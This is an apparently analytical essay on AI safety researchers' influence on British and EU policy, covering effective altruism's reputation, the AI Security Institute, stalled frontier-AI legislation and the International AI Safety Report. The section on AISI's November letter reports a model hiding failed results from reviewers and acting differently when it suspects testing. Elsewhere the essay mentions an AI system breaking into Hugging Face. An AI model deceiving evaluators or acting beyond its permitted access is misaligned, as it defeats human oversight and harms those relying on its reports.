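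Pledges give a rough idea of how active the movement is in each country. In 2025, according to Herbert and mariekedev, 4.8 people per million in the Netherlands took a full or trial Giving What We Can pledge. The rate was 3.9 in Britain, 1.7 in the United States and 1.6 in Germany. So a British official is, if anything, more likely than an American one to have met an effective altruist.

National polls may also miss the people who matter most here. Americans who know the movement are disproportionately male, well paid, between 25 and 45, and educated at a small number of famous universities, which is roughly the profile of a congressional or ministerial adviser. Awareness may be similarly concentrated in German-speaking countries. In *Effektiver Altruismus als philosophische Ethik und soziale Bewegung*, von Schnurbein wrote that hardly any initiative of recent years had caused so much discussion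 among non-profit organisations. Yet donations made on the movement's principles came to about €11.3 million in Germany, roughly a thousandth of the €11.7 billion market. We would learn more about stigma from a poll of political advisers in Washington, London and Brussels than from any survey of the public.

### What people who know it think of it

In early 2025, between 65% and 70% of Americans who knew effective altruism viewed it positively, and between 20% and 28% viewed it negatively. The previous wave of the survey, *Pulse 2024*, had a much closer result under the strict count, with 51% positive and 38% negative. Opinion probably didn't improve between the two waves. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change, and if 1% of 5,600 people pass the test, the strict count includes about 56 people.

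There is some evidence that the FTX scandal damaged effective altruism's reputation. People who knew of both effective altruism and FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 from people who knew only of the movement. This is consistent with EA stigma, although people who follow financial scandals may also be more sceptical of philanthropists in general. Rethink Priorities then read a short, friendly description of the movement to everyone who hadn't heard of it, and only 7% disliked it. Republicans were less positive than Democrats (50% against 67%), and their opinion had fallen more since 2024. All these interviews took place months before David Sacks began his campaign against the movement, so they don't measure its effect.

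There is no good evidence on what people in other countries who know the movement think of it. The closest is a British study from 2024, *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, in which Rethink Priorities asked roughly 1,200 adults how much they liked several ideas on a scale from 1 to 7. AI safety scored 6.00, effective giving 5.65, and effective altruism about the same as effective giving. Longtermism scored lowest, at 4.75.

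This is good news for anyone campaigning for AI safety in Britain, but it is weak evidence about reputation, because respondents were rating descriptions they had just read. *Would UK respondents like “effective giving” or “AI safety” more?*, a prediction market the researchers ran on the result, gives the wording. They described AI safety as "ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation", which few people would object to. They described effective altruism as a movement looking for the best ways to help others, and did not mention FTX or AI. In an American part of the same study, some people saw only the names, and most names then scored lower because more people stayed neutral. Effective altruism has no reputation, good or bad, with most of the public.

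### London, autumn 2023

British journalists linked the government's AI policy to effective altruism before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. On 30 October 2023, two days before Rishi Sunak's government opened the first AI Safety Summit, Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* warned of "the spectre of effective altruism" in the group behind the summit. The article came out of an investigation by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that works on democracy, data and disinformation.

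The investigation documented real ties for two people. One was Paul Christiano, whose appointment in Washington caused trouble a few months later. He had written in support of effective altruism on the movement's platforms and his own blogs. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Christiano worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director. He also sat on the board of Ought, an organisation that had taken $5 million from FTX's fund in 2022.

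The other was David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce. He had worked as a freelance career mentor for 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, and had received about $2.3 million from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to the movement. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally" received the money, but it appears to have been research grants.

The complaints about two other members concerned their ties to technology companies. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal had taken about $10 million from Google since 2016. The Citizens attributed the summit's focus on catastrophe to both Big Tech and effective altruism, and complained that the summit barely covered algorithmic bias, monopolies and disinformation.

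This is better evidence of ties than The Daily Beast offered in Washington, where it could count posting on a particular internet forum as a tie. But it is no better as evidence of influence, because The Citizens described careers and bank transfers without establishing what any of the four had argued for inside the taskforce. Their best question was more modest. They asked why the government hadn't also chosen experts "with a different outlook towards Artificial Intelligence".

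Byline Times also pointed readers to a Politico story on the same theme, Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. American critics also cited the story. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* refers to it in arguing that existential worries have "often eclipsed" the material harms of corporate AI.

*Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (Orlowski, 2023), a column in the online magazine Spiked, came closest to the way American officials would later talk. Orlowski wrote that politicians had joined "a strange elite cult" and that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". His one striking fact was that existential risk took up only three paragraphs on the last of the 62 pages of Britain's National AI Strategy in September 2021, but was at the top of the government's agenda by the middle of 2023. He attributed this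 change to technology advisers and about $500 million of effective altruists' money. That figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks would rely on two years later. Orlowski gave little weight to ChatGPT's release between those dates, which is the obvious alternative explanation.

Orlowski also quoted an unnamed Whitehall insider, who told him that people who questioned the new consensus could "kiss goodbye to a career". As a columnist attacking that consensus, Orlowski had good reason to make it sound oppressive. But if the insider was even partly right, the sceptics were the ones in Whitehall with a reputation problem a year after FTX collapsed.

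### Brussels and the human-rights objection

The label also came up in Brussels. In March 2026, as the European Commission prepared to enforce the AI Act's main rules, Luca Bertuzzi published a comment piece, *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), in MLex, a news service for companies and their lawyers. He wrote that many officials in the safety unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, have links to effective altruism. He described effective altruism as competing with an older tradition of AI ethics, based on human rights, over which risks the office should put first, and he thought the side focused on catastrophe was gaining ground.

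"Links" can cover a grant, an old job or a sincere conviction, which are very different things to hold against a civil servant. But if Bertuzzi is right about the numbers, ties to the movement didn't keep these people out of the Commission, even more than three years after FTX collapsed. His article may have made life harder for them, since its readers include the companies that the office regulates.

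The philosophical case for the human-rights side comes from AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated systems, often in Germany and Switzerland. In its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously and accept that future people matter, but they reject the reasoning longtermists use to rank those risks.

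Part of their objection is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with the full range of human mental abilities. Müller and Spielkamp argue that once people treat AGI as certain to arrive, they debate how to survive it and stop asking whether anyone should build it. This criticism fits some of the philosophers they quote better than it fits the safety researchers who have spent years asking governments to slow AI development.

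Müller and Spielkamp object mainly to the arithmetic. Longtermists often compare policies by expected value, which means multiplying how good or bad an outcome would be by its probability. If a trillion people might live in the future, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on paper, far more than a new hospital would. Müller and Spielkamp object to both numbers in the multiplication. The probability comes from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened, so nobody can check it the way they could check a coin's odds by tossing it many times. The number of future lives is so large that it outweighs every present concern, whatever the probability.

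This treatment harms rights most, because a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would do more good elsewhere, and a method that only adds up benefits cannot account for that. Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that longtermists prefer to focus on disasters with short causal chains that are easy to model. Human rights violations could lead to catastrophe too, by weakening democracies that might then fail to cooperate against some later threat to everyone. They think this route gets far less attention, though they concede that the suspicion needs empirical research.

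This is a good argument against a certain kind of longtermism. It is a weaker argument against the policies that safety researchers have asked for, because the case for those policies doesn't depend on a trillion future people. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive means 80 million expected deaths. Müller and Spielkamp would answer, rightly, that nobody knows the chance is 1%. But governments prepare for wars and pandemics without reliable frequencies, and it isn't clear why they should need them to prepare for AI.

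They also argue that distant risks suit AI companies because they cost nothing today. In their view, the companies keep profiting if AI stays under control, and if it doesn't, no one survives and profits no longer matter. This is hard to reconcile with the industry's fight against SB 1047.

### Similar suspicions, opposite demands

European and American critics share some arguments and evidence. The Citizens accused technology giants of "pulling up the drawbridge" behind them, which is the same charge of regulatory capture that American critics make. Müller and Spielkamp draw on American evidence, pointing to Politico's Washington reporting and to one of the fellows in the Senate.

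Sacks and his allies used the label against rules on AI, while The Citizens and AlgorithmWatch want rules but fear that governments will write them for the wrong dangers. If Sacks wins the argument, safety researchers will have no law to rely on. If AlgorithmWatch wins, Europe still has a law and an office to enforce it, but the office's staff spend more of their time on discrimination, surveillance and the effects of data centres. A safety researcher could accept that outcome, and might even get some of the staff's time.

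The two sides disagree about whether the movement helps or opposes the tech industry. Müller and Spielkamp write that effective altruism and longtermism suit Silicon Valley and the politics allied with it, "especially from the current US administration". That same year, Sacks was treating the movement as the industry's enemy.

The critics differed more clearly in power than in geography. Deborah Raji and others made the European complaint in Washington in 2023, and Orlowski made something like the later American one in London. But The Citizens, AlgorithmWatch, Orlowski and Bertuzzi are campaigners and journalists, while Sacks was in government.

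It is not established whether any minister in London or commissioner in Brussels acted on the criticism. Sunak's department didn't answer Byline Times, and the summit on frontier AI went ahead within days. The government may have been indifferent to the criticism, or it may just have been far too late to change the programme. Two months later, Orlowski complained that ministers believed the warnings. None of this rules out someone privately advising against a candidate, which is how stigma would normally work in a civil service.

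Effective altruism's reputation in Asia is unknown. Silence about the movement in Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore, Delhi or Beijing does not show that it has a clean name there, because officials may never have heard of it, may know of it and not care, or may discuss it in their own languages and in private. Any influence that safety researchers have in those capitals is therefore weak evidence about reputation.

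The data on awareness don't support the idea that the label carried less weight abroad, at least in the one country where anyone has measured it. There are no comparable data on opinion outside the United States. The idea has the most support when it comes to political attacks using the label in Britain and the EU, but only from 2025. In October 2023, reporters in London and Washington published much the same article about their governments' AI advisers within weeks of each other. British safety researchers did their work that autumn under about as much press suspicion as their American colleagues. A documented gap appears only after the White House began using the label, and by then Britain had also changed its government.

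## How much say have safety researchers had in British policy?

Safety researchers have worked inside the British government since 2023, under three prime ministers from two parties. Their well-funded institute has tested several of the most capable models before release, and in November 2026 the prime minister quoted its warnings to a parliamentary committee. But Britain still has no law on frontier AI, and its governments have put off giving anyone the legal power to act on what the researchers find.

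### A taskforce, a summit and an institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a group that became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The following year, Congress allowed the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had just published a Financial Times essay asking for a slower race towards "God-like AI".

The heads of the AI companies also had a part in the creation of Britain's institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them".

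Hogarth recruited from the companies and from the small field of AI safety research. Paul Christiano and Yoshua Bengio gave advice, and David Krueger joined as a researcher. Geoffrey Irving later came from Google DeepMind to direct research. Jade Leung came from OpenAI in October 2023, a year after FTX collapsed. She had earlier co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that had Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley on its board and had taken grants from Open Philanthropy. This documented tie to an EA funder didn't stop her from becoming the institute's chief technology officer and then the prime minister's adviser on AI.

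On 1 and 2 November 2023 Sunak held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of trouble keeping AI systems under control. Five years earlier, a European expert group had reduced the same worry to a footnote. The countries at the summit also commissioned a scientific report on the risks, and leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release.

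Sunak also announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that governments needed to understand AI better before they could regulate it well. The institute would gather evidence so that nobody would be "caught off guard". This order made sense in 2023, when hardly anyone in government could have examined a frontier model. But officials never explained how much understanding would be enough, so a minister who wanted to wait could always say it was too early for a law.

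The companies' promise to allow testing was voluntary, and some soon broke it. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The MPs asked the next government to name the companies that had refused.

AISI's access to models improved, at least for a while. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said afterwards that many countries wanted to learn from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and its successor, Fable, before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*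 (2026)).

### The unwritten bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie quotes the promise in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and asks the government to keep it. The proposed regulation was close to what safety researchers had been asking for, since it would focus on frontier AI and leave most businesses alone. Labour won the election, and Keir Starmer became prime minister.

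The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, soon assured executives from Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta that the bill would focus on large language models like the one behind ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The bill would also have moved AISI to arm's length from ministers.

No bill appeared, and over the next year the government's answers in Parliament became vaguer. In March 2025 an MP asked about giving AISI powers over frontier models. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). When Clark answered a similar question in July, she no longer mentioned legislation on powerful models and said that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*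 (2025)). Baroness Lloyd told the Lords much the same in October, according to Parallel Parliament. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the coming session, included no AI bill.

Regulating AI at the point of use means that existing regulators oversee how their own industries use it. Health regulators look at hospitals, and financial regulators look at banks. This works reasonably well for a biased lending tool, because the tool can't hurt anyone until a bank uses it, and the bank already has a regulator.

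Regulating AI at the point of use works badly for the dangers that safety researchers worry about most. OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was still testing it. The system had no customers yet, so there was no point of use and no regulator responsible for watching it. Ritchie argues that Labour's manifesto promise relied heavily on hypothetical abilities at the time, and that AI systems have since gained them. His main example is Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

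### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, JD Vance had attacked AI regulation at the Paris summit, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration.

Many people took the new name as a retreat. eWeek saw a turn towards business, and the AI Now Institute saw one towards defence, because AISI would be working with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory (*AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*). Kyle connected the change to growth, calling it "the logical next step" in responsible development and saying it would help "to unleash AI" (ADS Group, *UK AI Security Institute established*).

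But the institute's research on severe risks continued. Security had been part of its job from the start. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle's letter to Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, cited Bengio's scientific report for the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals who misuse them, and said the country must not ignore such risks. A ministerial statement on the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), presented safety as a condition of growth, saying that none of the government's economic plans were possible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents". Eight months later, Lloyd still listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects.

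Researchers who study bias lost the most. The government announced that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. NIST made a similar cut in Washington a month later.

### Why the bill stalled

Ministers cited growth more openly than any other reason. In one answer, Clark put off statutory powers and called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". eWeek noted fears that strict rules would drive investors away.

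Relations with Washington probably mattered too. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because instead of a short bill about a handful of companies, ministers now wanted a bigger one that also dealt with copyright. Musicians, authors and many peers were then in an angry dispute with the government over whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work without permission.

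There is less evidence about company lobbying. Kyle clearly wanted to reassure the large technology companies, which had an obvious interest in delay, but what they asked for in return isn't public.

None of these explanations involves effective altruism. The criticism closest to the American charge came from a House of Lords committee in early 2024, which warned of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink" and thought the debate had focused too much on catastrophe (IBTimes UK, *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*). The committee still wanted mandatory safety tests.

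The timing also counts against reputation as an explanation. Labour made its promise 19 months after FTX collapsed and seven months after OpenAI's board fired Altman, when both scandals were fresh. The plan failed after Donald Trump returned to office. The stigma could have affected British policy indirectly, if it helped turn the White House against AI safety and British ministers then followed. But the bill had already been in trouble for months when David Sacks began his public campaign against the movement in the autumn of 2025.

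### Burnham takes over

When Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, commentators did not expect AI to take up much of his time. Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was "not a priority" for him, and found that his team was trying to fit it into its other plans. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities against a harsher world.

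The summer's break-ins changed this. By November Burnham was calling it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office. Safety researchers' gains under him are therefore weak evidence about their reputation.

The prime minister began by appointing Kanishka Narayan, who had been responsible for AI policy as a junior minister under Starmer, as an AI minister who would attend cabinet. He also appointed Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, to lead his new AI Taskforce.

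In September Leung gave up two full-time jobs, as the prime minister's adviser and as AISI's chief technology officer, for personal reasons. The change looked like another promotion because the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would also be security adviser to the new taskforce. The government promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". So the best-placed safety researcher in Whitehall had less time for the work just as the prime minister became interested. Still, Burnham praised her and kept her on, as Starmer had before him.

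Narayan (2026) set out the government's approach in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He began with the children who worked in the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect them, but the laws "achieved little" until 1833, when the state appointed four factory inspectors. He concluded that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws, and he placed AISI, which has more than a hundred technical experts, in that tradition.

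The comparison is good, but it also supports the other side. The inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill and enforce an Act of Parliament. AISI has many more experts than the factory inspectorate had, but it can't enter anywhere without an invitation. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but he has also said he doesn't want a bill just for the sake of having one.

The measures that went with the speech were mostly plans to look into things. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced that:

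- the government would extend two pilot projects in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government computer systems;
- ministers would explore whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it could cover loss of control, and how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses;
- AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents;
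- the government would support AI verification, meaning ways to check a developer's claims about how it built and tested a system.

The second of these matters most here because it brought loss of control into the discussion of a bill. But the bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and power suppliers. Unless ministers widen it, a hospital might have to report an attack by an AI agent while the company that built the agent would not.

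Narayan also told the companies: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was a request. California's SB 1047 would have made a similar rule law, but Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The AI Security Institute took the same line as Narayan that day in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It warned that the latest progress had outpaced several of the practices companies used to manage risk, and that dangers now appeared earlier, during development. But it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

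### MPs ask for powers

Members of Parliament were less patient. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the attack on Hugging Face and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee called for a new law and an oversight body covering everyone from the developer of a model to the organisation using it. Human rights campaigners and safety researchers have mostly competed for regulators' attention in Brussels, but in Britain both groups needed a law that the government wasn't offering.

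The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its own inquiry on 13 October. The first witnesses were former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. The MPs put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials. The chair, Liam Byrne, said in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), "We cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control."

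AISI serves ministers, and Parliament had not found it easy to reach. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting.

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee, whose eleven members came from Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats, praised AISI's research as "invaluable" but also described the limits of the institute's powers. AISI has no right to see a model before release or to learn of an incident. If its scientists think a model is unsafe and the company disagrees, the company decides.

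The MPs found ten gaps in British law and made recommendations on each. Several of the recommendations are familiar demands of safety researchers: a legal right of access to models, independent checks on safety claims, controls on models that companies use internally before release, proof of safety before release, and a power to stop deployment. The others include a definition of acceptable risk, mandatory incident reporting, extra safeguards for irreversible releases, a route to compensation, and protection for whistleblowers. More broadly, the committee suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

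The committee relied partly on Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, for its account of the dangers. He had described rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. The committee assessed the benefits using estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. It calculated that the economy might be up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

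Ministers had put off a bill for the sake of growth. The committee replied that safety rules would speed growth up, because people won't adopt a technology they don't trust and the summer's incidents had damaged trust. The economic figures support this argument. It is plausible for banks and hospitals, but less certain for the companies that build frontier models, which mostly operate in the United States and could offer Britain their products later or not at all.

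### A letter on Sunday and an answer on Monday

On Sunday 29 November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter, which the institute published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the letter.

The officials De Zoete and Burnikell told the prime minister that there were "no known methods" for making sure that an AI model always acts as its developers intend. This is the central claim of AI alignment research.

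They connected it to the automation of research. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, development speeds up and people have less time to check each model. The checks also get harder if the model conceals things. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected it was being examined. When the model reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning behind the actions.

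AISI had also been measuring how long a hacking task AI can complete on its own. That length used to double every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster (Woollacott (2026), *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

De Zoete and Burnikell believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham repeated this conclusion, including the uncertainty, to the Liaison Committee of senior MPs the next day. The Straits Times, in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), quotes him as adding that the future was not "all doom". He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis that weekend and planned to speak to Altman.

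Burnham called for a rule that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wanted other countries to agree on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office published in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

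Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham plans to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, but admitted that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's share isn't in the announcement.

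Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but he didn't promise a bill on frontier AI. His answer met some of the committee's demands in spirit and almost none in law:

| What the committee found missing | What the government had offered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A legal right to examine models | Testing by AISI, with the companies' agreement |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Support for AI verification; one of the four guardrails proposed to the G20 |
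| Mandatory reporting of incidents | A study of AI incidents and near misses under the cyber security rules; another of the guardrails |
| Controls on models before release | AISI's work with companies on voluntary best practice |
| A power to stop deployment | Narayan's request that companies not release what they can't control |

An international agreement might achieve more than a British law, because most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese. But G20 agreements aren't binding, and the group works by consensus. The Manchester Compact therefore needs the Trump administration's consent, so a reputation formed in Washington may affect the work of AISI's researchers in London.

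### Do company ties explain it better?

A sceptic could argue that safety researchers' expertise had little to do with their influence. On this view, British leaders wanted good relations with a few American companies, and they listened to safety researchers because those companies employed them and shared some of their views.

Two men's careers lend the theory some support. Matt Clifford represented Sunak at the Bletchley summit and later wrote Starmer's plan for AI and growth. In 2026 he took what Onwurah called "a global lobbying role" with Anthropic, and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Onwurah told Narayan in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that this was "a clear conflict of interest". Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic. Officials who vetted his appointment noted that he had been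 "the driving force" behind the summit (UK government, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*).

The theory also explains why Britain has an institute but no law, which is probably close to what the companies would have designed themselves. A company that cooperates with AISI gets free tests and prestige, and can take back anything it gives up. A law would cost it money and might delay a release.

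But AISI can be useful to the companies without being under their control. In November, for example, it told the prime minister that OpenAI's latest model hid its failures. Anthropic's friends in London have not guaranteed access to its models either. The Financial Times reported that the company had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter with Burnham in the Commons (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

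The American government can also interfere with access. Manthorpe describes the alarm abroad when the Trump administration cut off access to Fable. When Narayan announced in October that AISI was testing the newest models, the Cabinet Office said this followed work with the developers "and the US Government".

The two explanations are also hard to separate because the companies and the safety field share so many people. Leung, Christiano and Irving had all worked at AI companies before they joined government, and they were useful partly because of that experience. Company ties probably explain how AISI gets models to test, but they don't explain what its scientists report after testing them.

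### The five questions

Safety researchers have done better at getting government posts in Britain than almost anywhere else. Leung advised or worked for three prime ministers, and her tie to an EA-funded research group never seems to have counted against her. De Zoete, by contrast, was a political adviser before he ran AISI, and an institute that depends on persuading ministers may need someone with that background.

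Safety researchers have also written important texts. AISI's letter reached the prime minister on a Sunday, and he quoted it to MPs the next day. The institute is drafting the standards for the G20. It isn't public who wrote Labour's manifesto promise, so it would be wrong to credit safety researchers with that.

Two of the three ideas that mark a policy as the work of safety researchers are now common in British documents. Loss of control appears in Kyle's 2025 letter and in the plans for the cyber bill, and testing by outsiders has been AISI's purpose from the beginning. The third idea, capability thresholds, is less common. The committee's first complaint was that Britain had never defined which risks are acceptable, and without that definition nobody can specify when a developer must stop.

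Britain has no binding rules on frontier AI. AISI has continued through a change of governing party, a change of prime minister and a change of name, but the government dropped a promised law from its programme without any minister having to defend a draft.

AISI was hiring EA-linked researchers and testing models long before the incidents of July 2026, so fear of rogue agents can't explain its influence, and the stigma of effective altruism can't have disqualified those researchers in London. But Britain, where politicians hardly mention effective altruism, has passed no laws on frontier AI, while California and New York have passed laws with fines in the country where politicians attack the movement most.

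## Did the International AI Safety Report give safety researchers influence over governments?

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned a scientific report on the risks of the most capable AI. Safety researchers have since helped write two full editions, with about 30 countries taking part. No government has promised to act on the report, so it is a useful test of how much researchers can change what ministers do by influencing what they read.

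### Who writes it, and who can change it

Britain, as the summit's host, asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead the work. AISI runs the secretariat with Bengio's institute in Montreal. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, AISI will continue to do so until the countries involved agree on a long-term international home. An interim version of the report came out in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the Delhi summit.

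Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the second edition. A team of more than 30 people wrote the sections, and outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior advisers (mostly eminent academics), companies, civil society organisations, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate.

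Governments can comment on the report but can't veto a sentence. The report's panel gives "technical feedback only", and Bengio has ultimate responsibility. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. That is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government finds it harder to disown a sentence it has approved. Bengio's writers kept control of their text but didn't get that commitment from governments.

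They also follow a rule against recommending policy. They can assess how well a safeguard works, but they can't tell ministers to require it.

### A professor rather than a movement

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* calls him one of the "godfathers" of AI. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build trustworthy AI. It has CAN$300 million in funding from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

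A minister who has never heard of longtermism can trust Bengio on AI because he helped invent it. He spent most of his career making AI more capable and began to warn about it publicly only after ChatGPT came out, so officials who dislike effective altruism have less reason to suspect that his warnings come from a philosophy about the far future.

Critics can still link Bengio to effective altruism, because Open Philanthropy was an early donor to his nonprofit, LawZero, and he supported SB 1047. But when The Citizens looked into the British taskforce in 2023, their complaint about him was that his institute had taken money from Google.

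Prestige also gives safety researchers only limited influence, because the prizewinners disagree. LeCun has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S.", so governments can cite an equally distinguished sceptic.

### The names on the list

The contributor lists give some idea of how much of the writing team came from the AI safety field. The count below compares the second edition with the first, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). It includes the scientific lead, lead writers, chapter leads, core writers and writing group, each classified by the employer listed beside their name. An employer counts as an AI safety organisation if it works mainly on severe risks from advanced AI or on how to govern them.

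| Listed employer | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 4 | 7 |
| Borderline | 2 | 3 |
| None ("independent") | 1 | 2 |
| University, public research institute or other body | 23 | 21 |
| Total | 30 | 33 |

Of the seven writers in 2026, two came from Forethought and one each from SaferAI, the KIRA Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI and Apollo Research. The borderline employers are Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI; the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which also works on other extreme risks; and Telic Research, which is little known.

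Safety organisations supplied between 21% and 30% of the writers in 2026, up from between 13% and 20% in 2025, but they were less well represented in the lead roles. In 2025 the lead writer was Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, working with a scientific lead from Bengio's institute. The lead writers in 2026 were Stephen Clare, who was independent, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, a French public research institute.

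These figures are a minimum count of safety researchers, because many of them work at universities. The figures also don't indicate what anyone believes, and the lists don't show who wrote which section.

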